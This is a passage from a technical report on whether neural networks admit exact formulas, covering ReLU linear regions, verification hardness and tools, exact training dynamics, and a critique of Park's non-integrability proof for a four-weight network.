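| 3 | 6,136 | 537 billion |
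| 4 | about 7,060 | 4.36 million billion |

Going from two layers to four multiplies the upper bound on the number of regions by about 66 million but the estimated number by only 1.6. The upper bound is therefore almost useless as a guide to how many regions these networks have.

Training can reduce the number further. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews several studies of this. In one, the number of regions dropped rather suddenly late in training, just as the network became harder to fool with small changes to its input. In another, on networks that learned by trial and error, the regions became less dense along the paths the networks took.

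Exact counts of linear regions are harder to obtain. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) compared faster ways of bounding the number of regions with exact counts for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Those networks had only 22 hidden neurons, and the experiments ran on a machine with 40 processors and 132 gigabytes of memory.

The number of regions that real data fall into may matter more for explaining a network's decisions than the total number of regions. Barua and colleagues counted the regions occupied by data in small trained networks. One network had a single hidden layer of eight neurons and classified emails as spam or legitimate from 57 measurements. Because it had more inputs than neurons, all 256 on/off patterns would normally occur for some possible input, and the roughly 3,680 training emails fell into 195 of the corresponding regions.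 In a network with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, the same emails fell into 1,981 regions.

That is fewer than two emails per region, so the exact description is hardly shorter than a list of the emails. When Barua and colleagues tested the larger network on new emails, these fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. The description was much shorter for an easier task, which used a dataset of iris flowers with four measurements each. The training examples fell into only 12 regions in the eight-neuron network and 35 in the largest network.

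### Working out the exact description

To explain a single decision, we need only the formula for one region. Barua and colleagues run the network on an input, record which neurons are active, and multiply out the matrices. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of layers. The result shows exactly how much each input feature adds to or subtracts from each class's score. Popular explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box and only approximate these contributions.

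The formula holds only within its region, and an input may be close to the edge. Barua and colleagues estimated that a change of 0.5, on a common scale for all the flower measurements, would move 73% of the test flowers out of their region in the smallest network and 93% in the largest. These figures are rough because, for neurons in later layers, the calculation measures distance in the previous layer's outputs rather than in the flower measurements.

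Woods and colleagues use the regions to answer "why" and "why not" questions. To explain why a network chose a class, their method lists the inequalities that define the input's region, adds those that make the chosen class score highest, and removes any that follow from the others. In the seven-number network, the input x = 2 satisfies x > 0 and x > 1. The first follows from the second, so the explanation is that the output is 3.5 − x because x > 1. Checking for redundant inequalities takes about one linear program per neuron. (A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, and computers solve these efficiently.)

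To explain why the network did not choose another class, the method searches outwards through nearby patterns of active neurons until it finds a region where the other class could win. With n neurons, this may take up to 2ⁿ steps. Woods and colleagues expect the search to usually stop early, but they present the algorithms without experiments. They admit that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying", because the list of inequalities gets longer as the network grows and each inequality may involve every input.

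A description of the whole network has to cover every region. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) convert a ReLU network into what they call a Typed Affine Decision Structure. This resembles a decision tree, with a linear inequality at each branching point and a linear formula at the end of each path.

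They build it by passing an unknown input through the network as a symbol. At each ReLU, the calculation splits into an active case and an inactive one. Their first example is |x − y|, which a network can compute with one neuron for x − y and another for y − x. The first neuron splits the calculation according to whether x is at least y. If it is, y − x cannot be positive, so the second neuron is inactive and no further split is needed. After they remove the impossible paths, a single test remains, which gives x − y if x is at least y and y − x otherwise.

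Schlüter and colleagues then trained two networks on a version of this problem that fixed the right answers only at the corners of a square. The networks had the same architecture but different training settings. The researchers subtracted one network's structure from the other's to find exactly where the two disagreed. The difference was largest near the middle of the square and exceeded 0.3 in only eight regions. This is an a priori explanation that starts from the weights, since the researchers deduced how both networks behave at every point of the square without sampling any.

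The structure, however, can be exponentially larger than the network. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, a follow-up on handwritten digits, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) found that direct conversion worked only for quite small networks when the input was a full image of 784 pixels. They therefore compressed each image to a few numbers before feeding it to a network with five layers of ten neurons, and described the network only near a chosen image.

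With two numbers per image, the structure around one handwritten 9 had 51 nodes. It revealed a nearby image that looked almost identical but was classified by the network as a 5. With six numbers per image, the structure around a handwritten 1 had about 4,600 nodes. The compression also reduced the network's accuracy. It classified 46% of test images correctly with two numbers and 74% with six, compared with 91% for a network given the full image.

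### Checking a property for every input

People often want to know only whether the function has a particular property, such as whether any small change to an image could alter its classification. Checking such a property for every allowed input is called verification. This is easy for the seven-number network, because we can confirm that its output never exceeds 2.5 by checking just the three straight pieces.

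Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard in general. This means that a fast method for verifying them would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof rewrites a known hard problem, 3-SAT, as a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a number of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause on a list holds. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "A or B or not C". The organisers of a yearly contest for verification software use this idea to build test cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with one hidden layer, one input for each variable, one neuron for each clause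 and two more neurons for each variable.

We can build such a network with inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. We give each clause a neuron, such as ReLU(C − A − B) for "A or B or not C". If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause fails (C is true while A and B are false) and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

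Inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, could make an unsatisfiable formula appear satisfiable, so the remaining neurons rule them out. Two neurons per variable compute the tent map, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output sums these tent maps, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

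This result concerns the time that verification takes in the worst case, as the number of inputs and neurons grows. It does not rule out a formula, since the network in the construction is itself a short formula. Nor does it mean that an answer is out of reach, because a computer could always go through the on/off patterns one by one and solve a linear program for each. It also does not make a particular small network hard to check. (Finding good weights in the first place is a different problem, with its own hardness results.)

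Modern verifiers calculate bounds instead of going through every pattern. Suppose the input of the seven-number network lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The first neuron's sum is then between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second's is between 0.5 and 1.5, so both neurons are active. The formula 3.5 − x applies throughout, and the output must lie between 1 and 2. If the input lies between 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the second neuron's sum could be positive or negative. A verifier can then replace that ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which gives rougher bounds. If these are too rough to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one and recalculates the bounds for each.

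The winning program in the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting in this way. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Many of the problems cover only tiny changes to a single image, while one set of tests covers every possible state of a control system but uses networks with only two to six inputs and a few thousand weights.

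Some problems take too long to solve even when the input changes only slightly. Ladner and colleagues report a test of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of them overall, and on 14% for the worst network.

### GELU, SiLU and other smooth variants

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a function that has no corner, such as SiLU or GELU. SiLU(x) is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). GELU(x) is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x. Both are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, and curve smoothly in between.

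A network with these functions has no linear regions, so the case-by-case method no longer gives an exact description. We can see the effect in the absolute-value network. If SiLU replaces ReLU, the network computes

SiLU(x) + SiLU(−x) = x·tanh(x/2)

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function built from exponentials. The output is 0.46 at x = 1, where the ReLU version gives 1, and 4.93 at x = 5, where the ReLU version gives 5. The sharp corner at zero has become a rounded valley, but the function still has an exact formula. The same is true of larger networks, since each combines a finite number of sums, products and exponentials. GELU also needs the area under the bell curve, which is an antiderivative and so still counts as closed form in the broad sense that mathematicians use when they prove such results.

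Smooth functions also allow a power series expansion around zero, which ReLU does not. Near x = 0, the function x·tanh(x/2) equals x²/2 − x⁴/24 + x⁶/240 − …, and the first three terms give 0.4625 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.4621. This series converges only for x between about −3.14 and 3.14, and values further out need a series around another point.

In mathematics, a function is analytic if it equals a power series around every point. SiLU and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because no power series can reproduce its corner. This may lend the argument some false support, since "ReLU is not analytic" is true in the technical sense but doesn't imply that a ReLU network has no analytic description. If it did, switching to SiLU would remove the problem.

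Smooth activation functions can be bounded too. SiLU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.279 below it. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the seven-number network can therefore lower the output by at most 0.56 through the first neuron and raise it by at most 0.84 through the second. At x = 2 the ReLU version gives 1.5, so the SiLU version must give between 0.94 and 2.34. It gives 1.83. In a deep network these errors can build up from layer to layer, so practical tools need tighter bounds.

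In 2023, Nolte and colleagues wrote that methods that split a problem into cases were limited to networks made of linear pieces. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now also split problems with other nonlinear functions, and the 2026 contest included sigmoids, trigonometric functions and small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. SiLU is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x, so it poses no new difficulty in principle.

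A network with fixed weights therefore has a formula, and the obstacle is how long a useful description of it would be. The seven-number network needs three short cases, while the spam filter with 28 hidden neurons needs almost two thousand just to cover its training emails. Premise 2 could still be right about training, where we want a formula for the weights themselves.

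## Whether training follows a formula

A formula for training would express each weight in terms of the training time and the starting weights. Some networks have such a formula, and the smallest interesting example has two weights and no activation function.

### Two weights and no activation function

The network is f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Here w₁ is the weight going into the hidden neuron and w₂ is the weight on its output, which we wrote as v in the seven-number network. We train it by gradient flow on one example, x = 1 with target s, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − s)². With a dash for the rate of change over time, the weights follow

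w₁′ = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

w₂′ = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

These equations are nonlinear even though the network has no activation function, since multiplying them out gives terms such as w₁w₂². The nonlinearity arises because one layer's weight multiplies the other's, which happens in every network with more than one layer.

Let u stand for w₁w₂, the network's output at x = 1. By the product rule, u′ = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal, the equations keep them equal, so w₁² + w₂² = 2u and

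u′ = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. If the output starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.01 and s = 1, the output is 0.07 at t = 1, 0.36 at t = 2, 0.80 at t = 3 and 0.97 at t = 4. It reaches half its target at t ≈ 2.30. With s = 0.5 it gets halfway at t ≈ 3.89, so the network learns the weaker relationship later. We can work all this out before training starts. We can also see from the equations that learning begins slowly because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, and both are small at first.

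We can also find an explicit solution when the weights start unequal. The quantity c = w₁² − w₂² never changes, because its rate of change is 2w₁w₂(s − u) − 2w₂w₁(s − u), which is zero. Then w₁² + w₂² = √(c² + 4u²), which again leaves one equation for u alone, and we can solve it explicitly.

The conserved quantity matters because the output alone does not determine what happens next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, compare two starting points for this network with a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the output starts rising at a rate of 2 from the first and 4.25 from the second.

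The logistic solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), who used it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* to solve much larger networks without activation functions. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which engineers can often arrange by preprocessing, and that the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data. Training then splits into separate copies of the two-weight problem, one for each independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength, so the network learns the strongest patterns first.

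Saxe and colleagues then tested the formula where its assumptions fail. They started a linear network from small random weights, which do not line up with the data, and trained it to predict 1,000 features for each of 32 inputs. The formula matched the learning curves reasonably well. It also reasonably approximated the learning of a network with tanh activation functions on the same task, although they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

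According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have since solved other linear networks, usually also by restricting the data and the starting weights. Certain models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights can be solved too, including some with many neurons, but "no unified framework has emerged" for such networks.

### Adding a ReLU

Suppose we add a ReLU to the two-weight network, so that f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), and train it on the same example with s = 1. If both weights start at 0.1, the neuron stays active throughout training, so the ReLU has no effect and the output follows exactly the same logistic curve as before.

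If w₁ starts at −0.1, the neuron is inactive and the output is zero. A small change in either weight leaves the output at zero, so both slopes are zero. Training follows a formula in this case too, since the weights keep their starting values.

A neuron can also switch off during training. If w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.2, the output is negative and gradient flow pushes both weights towards zero. The conserved quantity is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so when w₁ reaches zero, at about t = 0.54, w₂ is −√0.03, or about −0.17. Training then stalls with an output of zero. Without the ReLU, w₁ would continue into negative values and the output would reach its target of 1. With one ReLU and one example, training therefore follows a formula with three cases, and the starting weights determine which case applies.

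With more than one example, a neuron can be active on some and inactive on others, and training can change which. The simplest illustration has a single trainable number b, in f(x) = ReLU(x + b). Let the targets be 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, and start from b = −0.5. At first the neuron is active only at x = 1, so b′ = 1 − b and

b(t) = 1 − 1.5e^(−t)

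If this continued, b would approach 1 and the network would fit the second example perfectly. But b passes zero at t = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The neuron is then also active at x = 0, where fitting the target requires a lower b. The equation becomes b′ = 1 − 2b, and b approaches 0.5.

We could still write everything down here because we could solve for the moment of switching. With several weights, that moment is usually the solution of an equation that mixes different exponentials, or of a more complicated one, and we have to find it numerically. Each switch also changes the equations that determine the next one, and a large network may have thousands of neurons switching on thousands of examples. ReLU makes training hard to describe because there are more and more switches to track, not because any step is mathematically impossible.

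Wang and colleagues study a ReLU network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of any width. They group neurons that are active on the same training examples. For neurons with incoming weight w, constant b and outgoing weight a, they need only five averages per group: those of aw, ab, a² + w², a² + b² and wb. As long as no neuron switches on or off, these averages determine the network's output on every training example and their own rates of change.

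In their test, a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 weights learned three examples, at x = −1, 0 and 1. Its neurons fell into three groups, so 15 equations replaced 720. The 15 equations gave the same outputs as the full calculation to about 13 decimal places. With three single-input examples, neurons can have only six possible patterns of activity, so even a million neurons would need at most 30 equations.

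This is a large reduction but not a closed form, because Wang and colleagues still solve the 15 equations numerically. They also stopped at t = 0.17, before any neuron had switched. The 15 numbers give the output only on the three training examples. Wang and colleagues show that an exact summary of the output for every possible input generally needs at least two thirds as many numbers as there are weights. They do not claim that a similar five-number reduction works for GELU or SiLU.

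A more basic question about ReLU is whether gradient flow is well defined, since the slope jumps at the corner. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) partly answers this. It proves that when a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns a target function over a continuous range of inputs, gradient flow from any starting weights has a solution for all time. A training path therefore exists in this case, whether or not it has a formula.

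### A theorem about four weights

The strongest published support for premise 2 comes from Park (2024), in *Absence of Closed-Form Descriptions for Gradient Flow in Two-Layer Narrow Networks*. The network has one hidden neuron and four weights:

F(x) = w₂·σ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a smooth activation function. Gradient flow trains the network on N examples, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Park's theorem is that no Liouvillian function gives the four weights for every time and every starting point. Liouvillian functions are those we can build with finitely many algebraic operations, exponentials and antiderivatives. They include logarithms, sines and GELU, so the theorem would exclude far more than the formulas of school algebra.

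Park also proves a related result about conserved quantities, or first integrals. A point moving steadily round a circle has two coordinates and one first integral, its squared distance from the centre, which confines it to a curve. In general, a system with n variables and n − 1 independent first integrals is completely integrable, because fixing their values leaves only a curve for the system to move along. Park uses a weaker notion of integrability, which allows fewer first integrals if the system has enough symmetries to compensate, and concludes that the four-weight network is not integrable even in this weaker sense.

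The proof starts with one training run that has a formula. GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, and at the bottom of the dip, b̂ ≈ −0.75, its slope is zero and its value is about −0.17. If we start with w₁ = 0 and b₁ = b̂, the hidden neuron gives the same output for every input, and the loss gradients for w₁ and b₁ are both zero, so these parameters never change. The other two follow simple exponentials, and the network's constant output settles at the average of the targets.

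Next, Park considers a run that starts a tiny distance away. The gap between the two runs follows a linear differential equation, called the variational equation. This equation is much easier to study than training, because mathematicians have a theory that determines when a linear differential equation has Liouvillian solutions.

The theory resembles the one that shows why there is no general formula for the roots of a fifth-degree polynomial. There we look at the ways of exchanging the roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them, and for a linear differential equation we look at the transformations of its solutions that preserve every relation between the solutions and their derivatives. These transformations form the differential Galois group. For y′ = y, whose solutions are multiples of eᵗ, the transformations only multiply solutions by constants, so the order in which we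 apply them makes no difference. In more complicated groups the order matters. A group is called "solvable" if we can build it up from pieces in which order makes no difference.

The second-order equations that Park ends up with have Liouvillian solutions exactly when the part of the group connected to the identity is solvable, according to *Non-integrability of some Hamiltonians with rational potentials* (Acosta-Humánez and Blázquez-Sanz, 2018). The equation y″ = ty, which describes light near the edge of a rainbow, fails this test. Its solutions, the Airy functions, are well defined but have no Liouvillian expression.

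Park argues that the variational equation has no Liouvillian solution either. If there were a Liouvillian formula for every training run, differentiating it with respect to the starting weights would show how a small change in those weights affects the run. That derivative would be a Liouvillian solution of the variational equation, so if no such solution exists, neither does the formula.

Park's result about first integrals relies on a theorem that Ayoul and Zung proved in *Galoisian obstructions to non-Hamiltonian integrability* (2009): if a system is integrable, the differential Galois groups of its variational equations are commutative, apart from finitely many extra pieces. Mathematicians have used the same family of methods to prove that the three-body problem is not integrable.

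### What the theorem covers

The proof needs an activation function that is analytic in the power-series sense and has a point where its slope is zero but its value and second derivative are not. GELU, SiLU and a similar function called Mish all have such a point at the bottom of their dip. The theorem does not apply to ReLU, the activation function named in premise 2, because ReLU has a corner. Tanh does not qualify either, because its slope is never zero. Park lists softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), among the functions that qualify, but its slope, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is also never zero.

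The result also applies only to gradient flow, not to Adam or any other method that takes discrete steps. It rules out a single formula for all starting points but does not rule out formulas that cover some of them, and the proof itself uses one of these.

Park expects that training larger networks follows no formula either, because more weights make training more complicated. Park presents this cautiously, as a conjecture, because nobody has a practical way to find the differential Galois group of a large system. The conjecture is plausible for typical networks, but size alone does not rule out a formula, since Saxe and colleagues solved linear networks with thousands of weights.

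### Checking the proof

The proof contains an error. The check below is this report's own, and a reader with some calculus can repeat it.

Let ω = N(σ(b̂)² + 1), and replace the time t with τ = e^(−ωt), which falls from 1 to 0 as training proceeds. The small displacements of w₁ and b₁ form a pair g, which follows

g′ = (Aτ + B)g

where the dash now means the rate of change with respect to τ. A and B are symmetric 2×2 tables of constants. A depends on the inputs, and B depends on how the targets vary around their average. Up to this point the algebra agrees with Park's.

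Park then eliminates one of the two displacements. This gives a single equation of the form h″ = P₁h′ + P₂h, where P₁ contains the term 1/(τ + d) for some constant d. A standard substitution turns it into y″ = r·y, with

r = P₁²/4 − P₁′/2 + P₂

The result depends on the coefficient of 1/(τ + d)² in r, which Park calls r₋₂. The first term contributes ¼. The derivative of 1/(τ + d) is −1/(τ + d)², so the second term contributes +½, and the third contributes nothing. The total is ¾, but the paper has −¼, which is what we get if the ½ has the wrong sign.

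The sign matters because Park next applies a lemma that rules out a Liouvillian solution unless −2 + √(1 + 4r₋₂) is a non-negative integer. With r₋₂ = −¼ this expression is −2, so the lemma applies, but with the correct value it is −2 + √4 = 0, and the lemma does not apply.

The lemma is also false as stated. The function y = √t·e^(t²/2) is Liouvillian and satisfies y″ = (t² + 2 − 1/(4t²))·y. The coefficient of 1/t² is −¼, as in the paper, so the lemma would rule out this solution.

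For one kind of data, the proof cannot be saved. If there is only one training example, its target is the average target, so B is zero. The equation becomes g′ = Aτg, and its solution is exp(Aτ²/2), an ordinary exponential of a table of numbers. We can also see directly that training on one example is simpler. The slope for w₁ is always x times the slope for b₁, so w₁ − x·b₁ never changes. If z = w₁x + b₁, a second conserved quantity is

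∫(σ/σ′)dz − ½(1 + x²)w₂²

Given these two quantities, the remaining steps are to compute ordinary integrals and invert the functions they define. These steps need not produce a Liouvillian formula, but this proof gives no reason to think one is impossible.

For most larger datasets, a different route leads to Park's conclusion. Instead of eliminating a displacement straight away, we first rotate the coordinates so that A has entries only on its diagonal. Let δ be the difference between those two entries, and let γ be the off-diagonal entry of B in the new coordinates. If we now eliminate one displacement, the troublesome 1/(τ + d) never appears. After we shift and rescale τ to a new variable z, the equation is

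y″ = (z²/4 + ½ + γ²/δ)·y

This is the parabolic cylinder equation, also called Weber's equation, with the constant n equal to −1 − γ²/δ. According to *Galoisian Approach to integrability of Schrödinger Equation* (2010), it has Liouvillian solutions only if n is an integer. So there is no Liouvillian solution unless γ²/δ is an integer.

For example, with GELU and two training examples (target 0 at x = 1 and target 1 at x = 2), γ²/δ is about −0.001, and no formula covers all training runs. If we raise the second target from 1 to about 31, the ratio reaches −1 and this obstacle disappears. Such coincidences are rare, because almost any small change to the data removes them. Park's argument relied on choosing the starting value of b₂ freely to avoid exceptional cases. Here that value cancels out of the ratio, so whether a case is exceptional depends on the data and the activation function.

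The claim about conserved quantities is also too broad. Park says the system has too few meromorphic first integrals, which are ratios of functions given by power series. But the variational equation has an irregular singularity at infinity. Hajto and Mohseni (2020), in *Tame topology and non-integrability of dynamical systems*, note that the underlying theorem then excludes only rational first integrals, which are ratios of polynomials. Acosta-Humánez and Blázquez-Sanz state their version of the theorem with the same restriction. The restriction does not affect the argument against a closed form, which does not use this theorem.

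Park's paper has only one version, dated 15 August 2024, and no correction seems to have followed. Stated cautiously, its result is that for GELU, SiLU and Mish, and for typical data with at least two examples, no Liouvillian formula describes every gradient-flow run of the four-weight network. The network is very small, but the result supports premise 2 if "analytic description" means a closed form for training from every starting point.

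### Conserved quantities in nonlinear networks

Even without a formula, mathematics can say a good deal about training. The conserved quantity of the two-weight network, for instance, has a counterpart in ReLU networks. If we replace σ with ReLU in Park's network, gradient flow conserves

w₁² + b₁² − w₂²

The reason is that ReLU(z) equals z times its slope on both sides of the corner. This makes the combined change in w₁² and b₁² exactly match the change in w₂², whatever the data. GELU and SiLU lack this property, so ReLU preserves more of the exact structure here than these smooth variants do.

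The same holds for each hidden neuron of a larger network. The seven-number network has two such quantities, 1² + 0² − 2² = −3 for the first neuron and 1² + (−1)² − (−3)² = −7 for the second. Both stay constant under gradient flow on any dataset, but only nearly constant under ordinary gradient descent. The single step in the first section, with a learning rate of 0.01, changes the first quantity from −3 to −2.9996.

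These quantities show which final weights training cannot reach. For example, the first neuron can never end with an outgoing weight of zero, because w² + b² would then have to be −3. But fixing two quantities still leaves seven weights free to move in five dimensions, so the description is far from complete.

Saxe and colleagues traced their conserved quantity to a symmetry. If we double w₁ and halve w₂, the network computes the same function. In physics, Noether's theorem links every continuous symmetry of this kind to a conserved quantity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that in neural networks, independent conserved quantities give independent symmetries, but some symmetries give no new conserved quantity. The paper's example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It has four independent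 continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, because a rotation of the hidden layer does not add one.

Nguyen and Montúfar count a quantity as conserved only if it stays constant for every dataset. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) defends this convention as a way to isolate what the architecture and the training method contribute. Park's first integrals only need to be constant for one fixed dataset. The quantity w₁ − x·b₁ from the single-example case would count under Park's definition but not under the stricter one, because it contains x. So we cannot tell from a complete list of quantities conserved in the stricter sense whether training on a particular dataset is integrable.

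### Where training ends up

We can also prove some facts about how training ends without knowing the path the weights take. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient flow has only two possible outcomes for fully connected networks of any size with common smooth activation functions, including GELU, SiLU, softplus and tanh. Either the weights settle at a point where the gradient is zero, or they grow without limit while the loss settles at a fixed value. The weights therefore cannot wander forever within a bounded region or circle around a set of solutions.

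This theorem covers Park's four-weight network with GELU, for which no general formula exists. The proof depends on every set we can define on the number line with the functions involved consisting of finitely many points and intervals. A function that oscillates forever, such as a sine, does not have this property. The theorem also requires a slope without jumps, which rules out ReLU even though ReLU has the property.

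Kranz and colleagues get a more specific prediction when the target is a polynomial such as x². With a large enough network and dataset, the loss can come as close to zero as we like but never reach it. If training starts with a low enough loss, the weights must therefore grow for ever. The proof applies only to gradient flow, but the weights also kept growing as the loss fell in experiments with mini-batch gradient descent and with Adam, including on handwritten digits. Someone could derive the growth under gradient flow from the specification, though this describes the general course of a run and not the value of any weight.

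### Calculating the path without a formula

Park concludes that numerical methods are necessary for following gradient flow, and suggests that researchers study how well these methods can approximate it. For a smooth activation function, a computer can calculate the path over any fixed stretch of time to any desired accuracy by taking small enough steps and carrying enough digits.

Calculating the result by following gradient flow in small steps is a deduction from the specification, but it is nearly the same as training the network, so it offers no shortcut. The 15 equations of Wang and colleagues are a shortcut as long as no neuron switches.

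An infinite series is another option. If the activation function is analytic, each weight equals a power series in t for at least a short time, and we can calculate every coefficient from the data and the starting weights. Park's theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns Liouvillian functions, which have to be finite expressions. The practical value may be small. Even for the two-weight network with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.01, the series around t = 0 converges only up to t ≈ 2.78, when the output is a little over 0.7. To go further, we have to start a new series from a later time. Similarly, in 1912 Karl Sundman published a series that solves almost every case of the three-body problem, but it converges so slowly that nobody uses it to predict orbits.

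### Between integrable and chaotic

Park says explicitly that a system can fail to be integrable without being chaotic, and places the gradient flow of neural networks between the two. One reason is that the loss falls at every moment until training stops. A path that always goes downhill can never return to a point it has left, so it cannot loop back and mix with its own past in the way that chaotic orbits do. (Training in separate steps is a different matter, and Park cites experiments that found locally chaotic behaviour there.)

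Hajto and Mohseni give an example that makes the gap between "not integrable" and "chaotic" very clear. They take a formula for a landscape with two coordinates,

F(x, y) = x³/3 + x²/2 + (x + y)²y² + y⁴/4

and consider a point that always moves in the steepest direction. This system fails the test for integrability, because its differential Galois group is not commutative. Yet every path is tame. Within any bounded region, for instance, a path that does not run along a given straight line can cross it only finitely many times.

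The example also shows that Park's two conclusions are separate. Hajto and Mohseni show non-integrability using an equation that can be solved with exponentials and one antiderivative, so that equation has Liouvillian solutions. This test can therefore show that a system lacks the conserved quantities and symmetries that would make it integrable without ruling out a closed form.

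## How hard the best weights are to find, and how sensitive training is

We would not need a formula for how the weights change during training if we could calculate the final weights directly, as we can in linear regression. Computer scientists have studied how much computation any method would need to find a neural network's best weights, and some of their results seem to support premise 2.

### Optimal training as a system of equations

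In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) asked whether, given an architecture, some training examples and a threshold, any weights bring the total error down to the threshold. They proved that this yes-or-no question is complete for a class of problems called ∃ℝ, the "existential theory of the reals".

A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if a computer can quickly translate it into the question of whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, x = √2 and y = 1/√2 satisfy x² = 2 and xy = 1, but nobody knows a fast method that works for long lists with many unknowns. "Complete" means the translation also works in the other direction, so a fast method for optimal training would solve every such list. ∃ℝ includes all the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe it also includes harder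 ones.

The networks that this proof shows are hard to train have no nonlinear activation functions, so every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Training them is hard because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. For instance, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x fits a target of 1 at x = 1 exactly when w₁w₂ = 1. Abrahamsen and colleagues need only equations of this form and sums such as x + y = z, because together these can express any polynomial system.

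They also had to leave out carefully chosen connections between neurons. If a linear network has every connection between neighbouring layers, finding the best weights becomes a standard regression problem with an explicit solution, as Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) explain in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*. So nonlinearity is not the only thing that makes the best weights hard to find.

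*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with ReLU, the problem is hard even for fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. It also shows that some datasets of whole numbers or fractions can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. For every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients), there is such a dataset whose perfect solutions all involve that number.

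Some algebraic numbers, such as the real root of x⁵ − x − 1, have no closed form using only arithmetic and roots. For the corresponding datasets, no set of best weights can be written entirely in that form either.

### Small networks and approximate answers

These results are about the worst case. Bertschinger and colleagues built their datasets to be difficult, and the hidden layer grows with the system of equations it has to represent. The results also require an exact optimum, and the researchers do not know whether it is equally hard to find weights that are close to optimal. A network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit the examples exactly, unless two of them give different targets for the same input.

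The best weights for the seven-number network are easy to find. Since ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for positive k, we can multiply each neuron's incoming weight and constant by the size of its outgoing weight, leaving an outgoing weight of 1 or −1. The network from the first section then becomes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x − 3) + 0.5.

Suppose there are 100 training examples with different inputs. On a line, each neuron is active either to the right or to the left of some point, so it can divide the examples in at most 200 ways. Two neurons and two signs give at most 200² × 4 = 160,000 cases. Within each case the output is linear in the remaining weights, so a computer can find the lowest squared error by a standard method. The lowest error across all the cases is the lowest the network can reach.

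This search follows an algorithm that Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee published in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Brand and colleagues extended it to deeper networks in which each hidden neuron has only one outgoing connection. For a network of fixed size, its running time grows only as a power of the number of examples, but the exponent rises steeply with the size of the network. It is still not known whether something similar is possible for every small ReLU network.

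The search for the best weights derives them a priori from the architecture, data and loss, but training may end at different weights.

### Weights that no algorithm can compute

Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, study a network with three inputs, three ReLU neurons, no added constants and output weights fixed at 1, which leaves nine weights to train. They prove that no algorithm can find the best weights for every dataset of 14 or more examples, or even guarantee to come within a distance of 3 of them.

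The proof assumes that the data are real numbers, which a computer can read only to finitely many digits at a time. This matters even in a simpler problem, such as finding the x between −1 and 1 that makes ax as large as possible. The answer is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. An algorithm that has read a million zeros after the decimal point still cannot determine the sign of a, and if it outputs an answer anyway, later digits may show that the answer is wrong. It can easily approximate the largest value of ax, which is the absolute value of a, even though it cannot reliably choose x.

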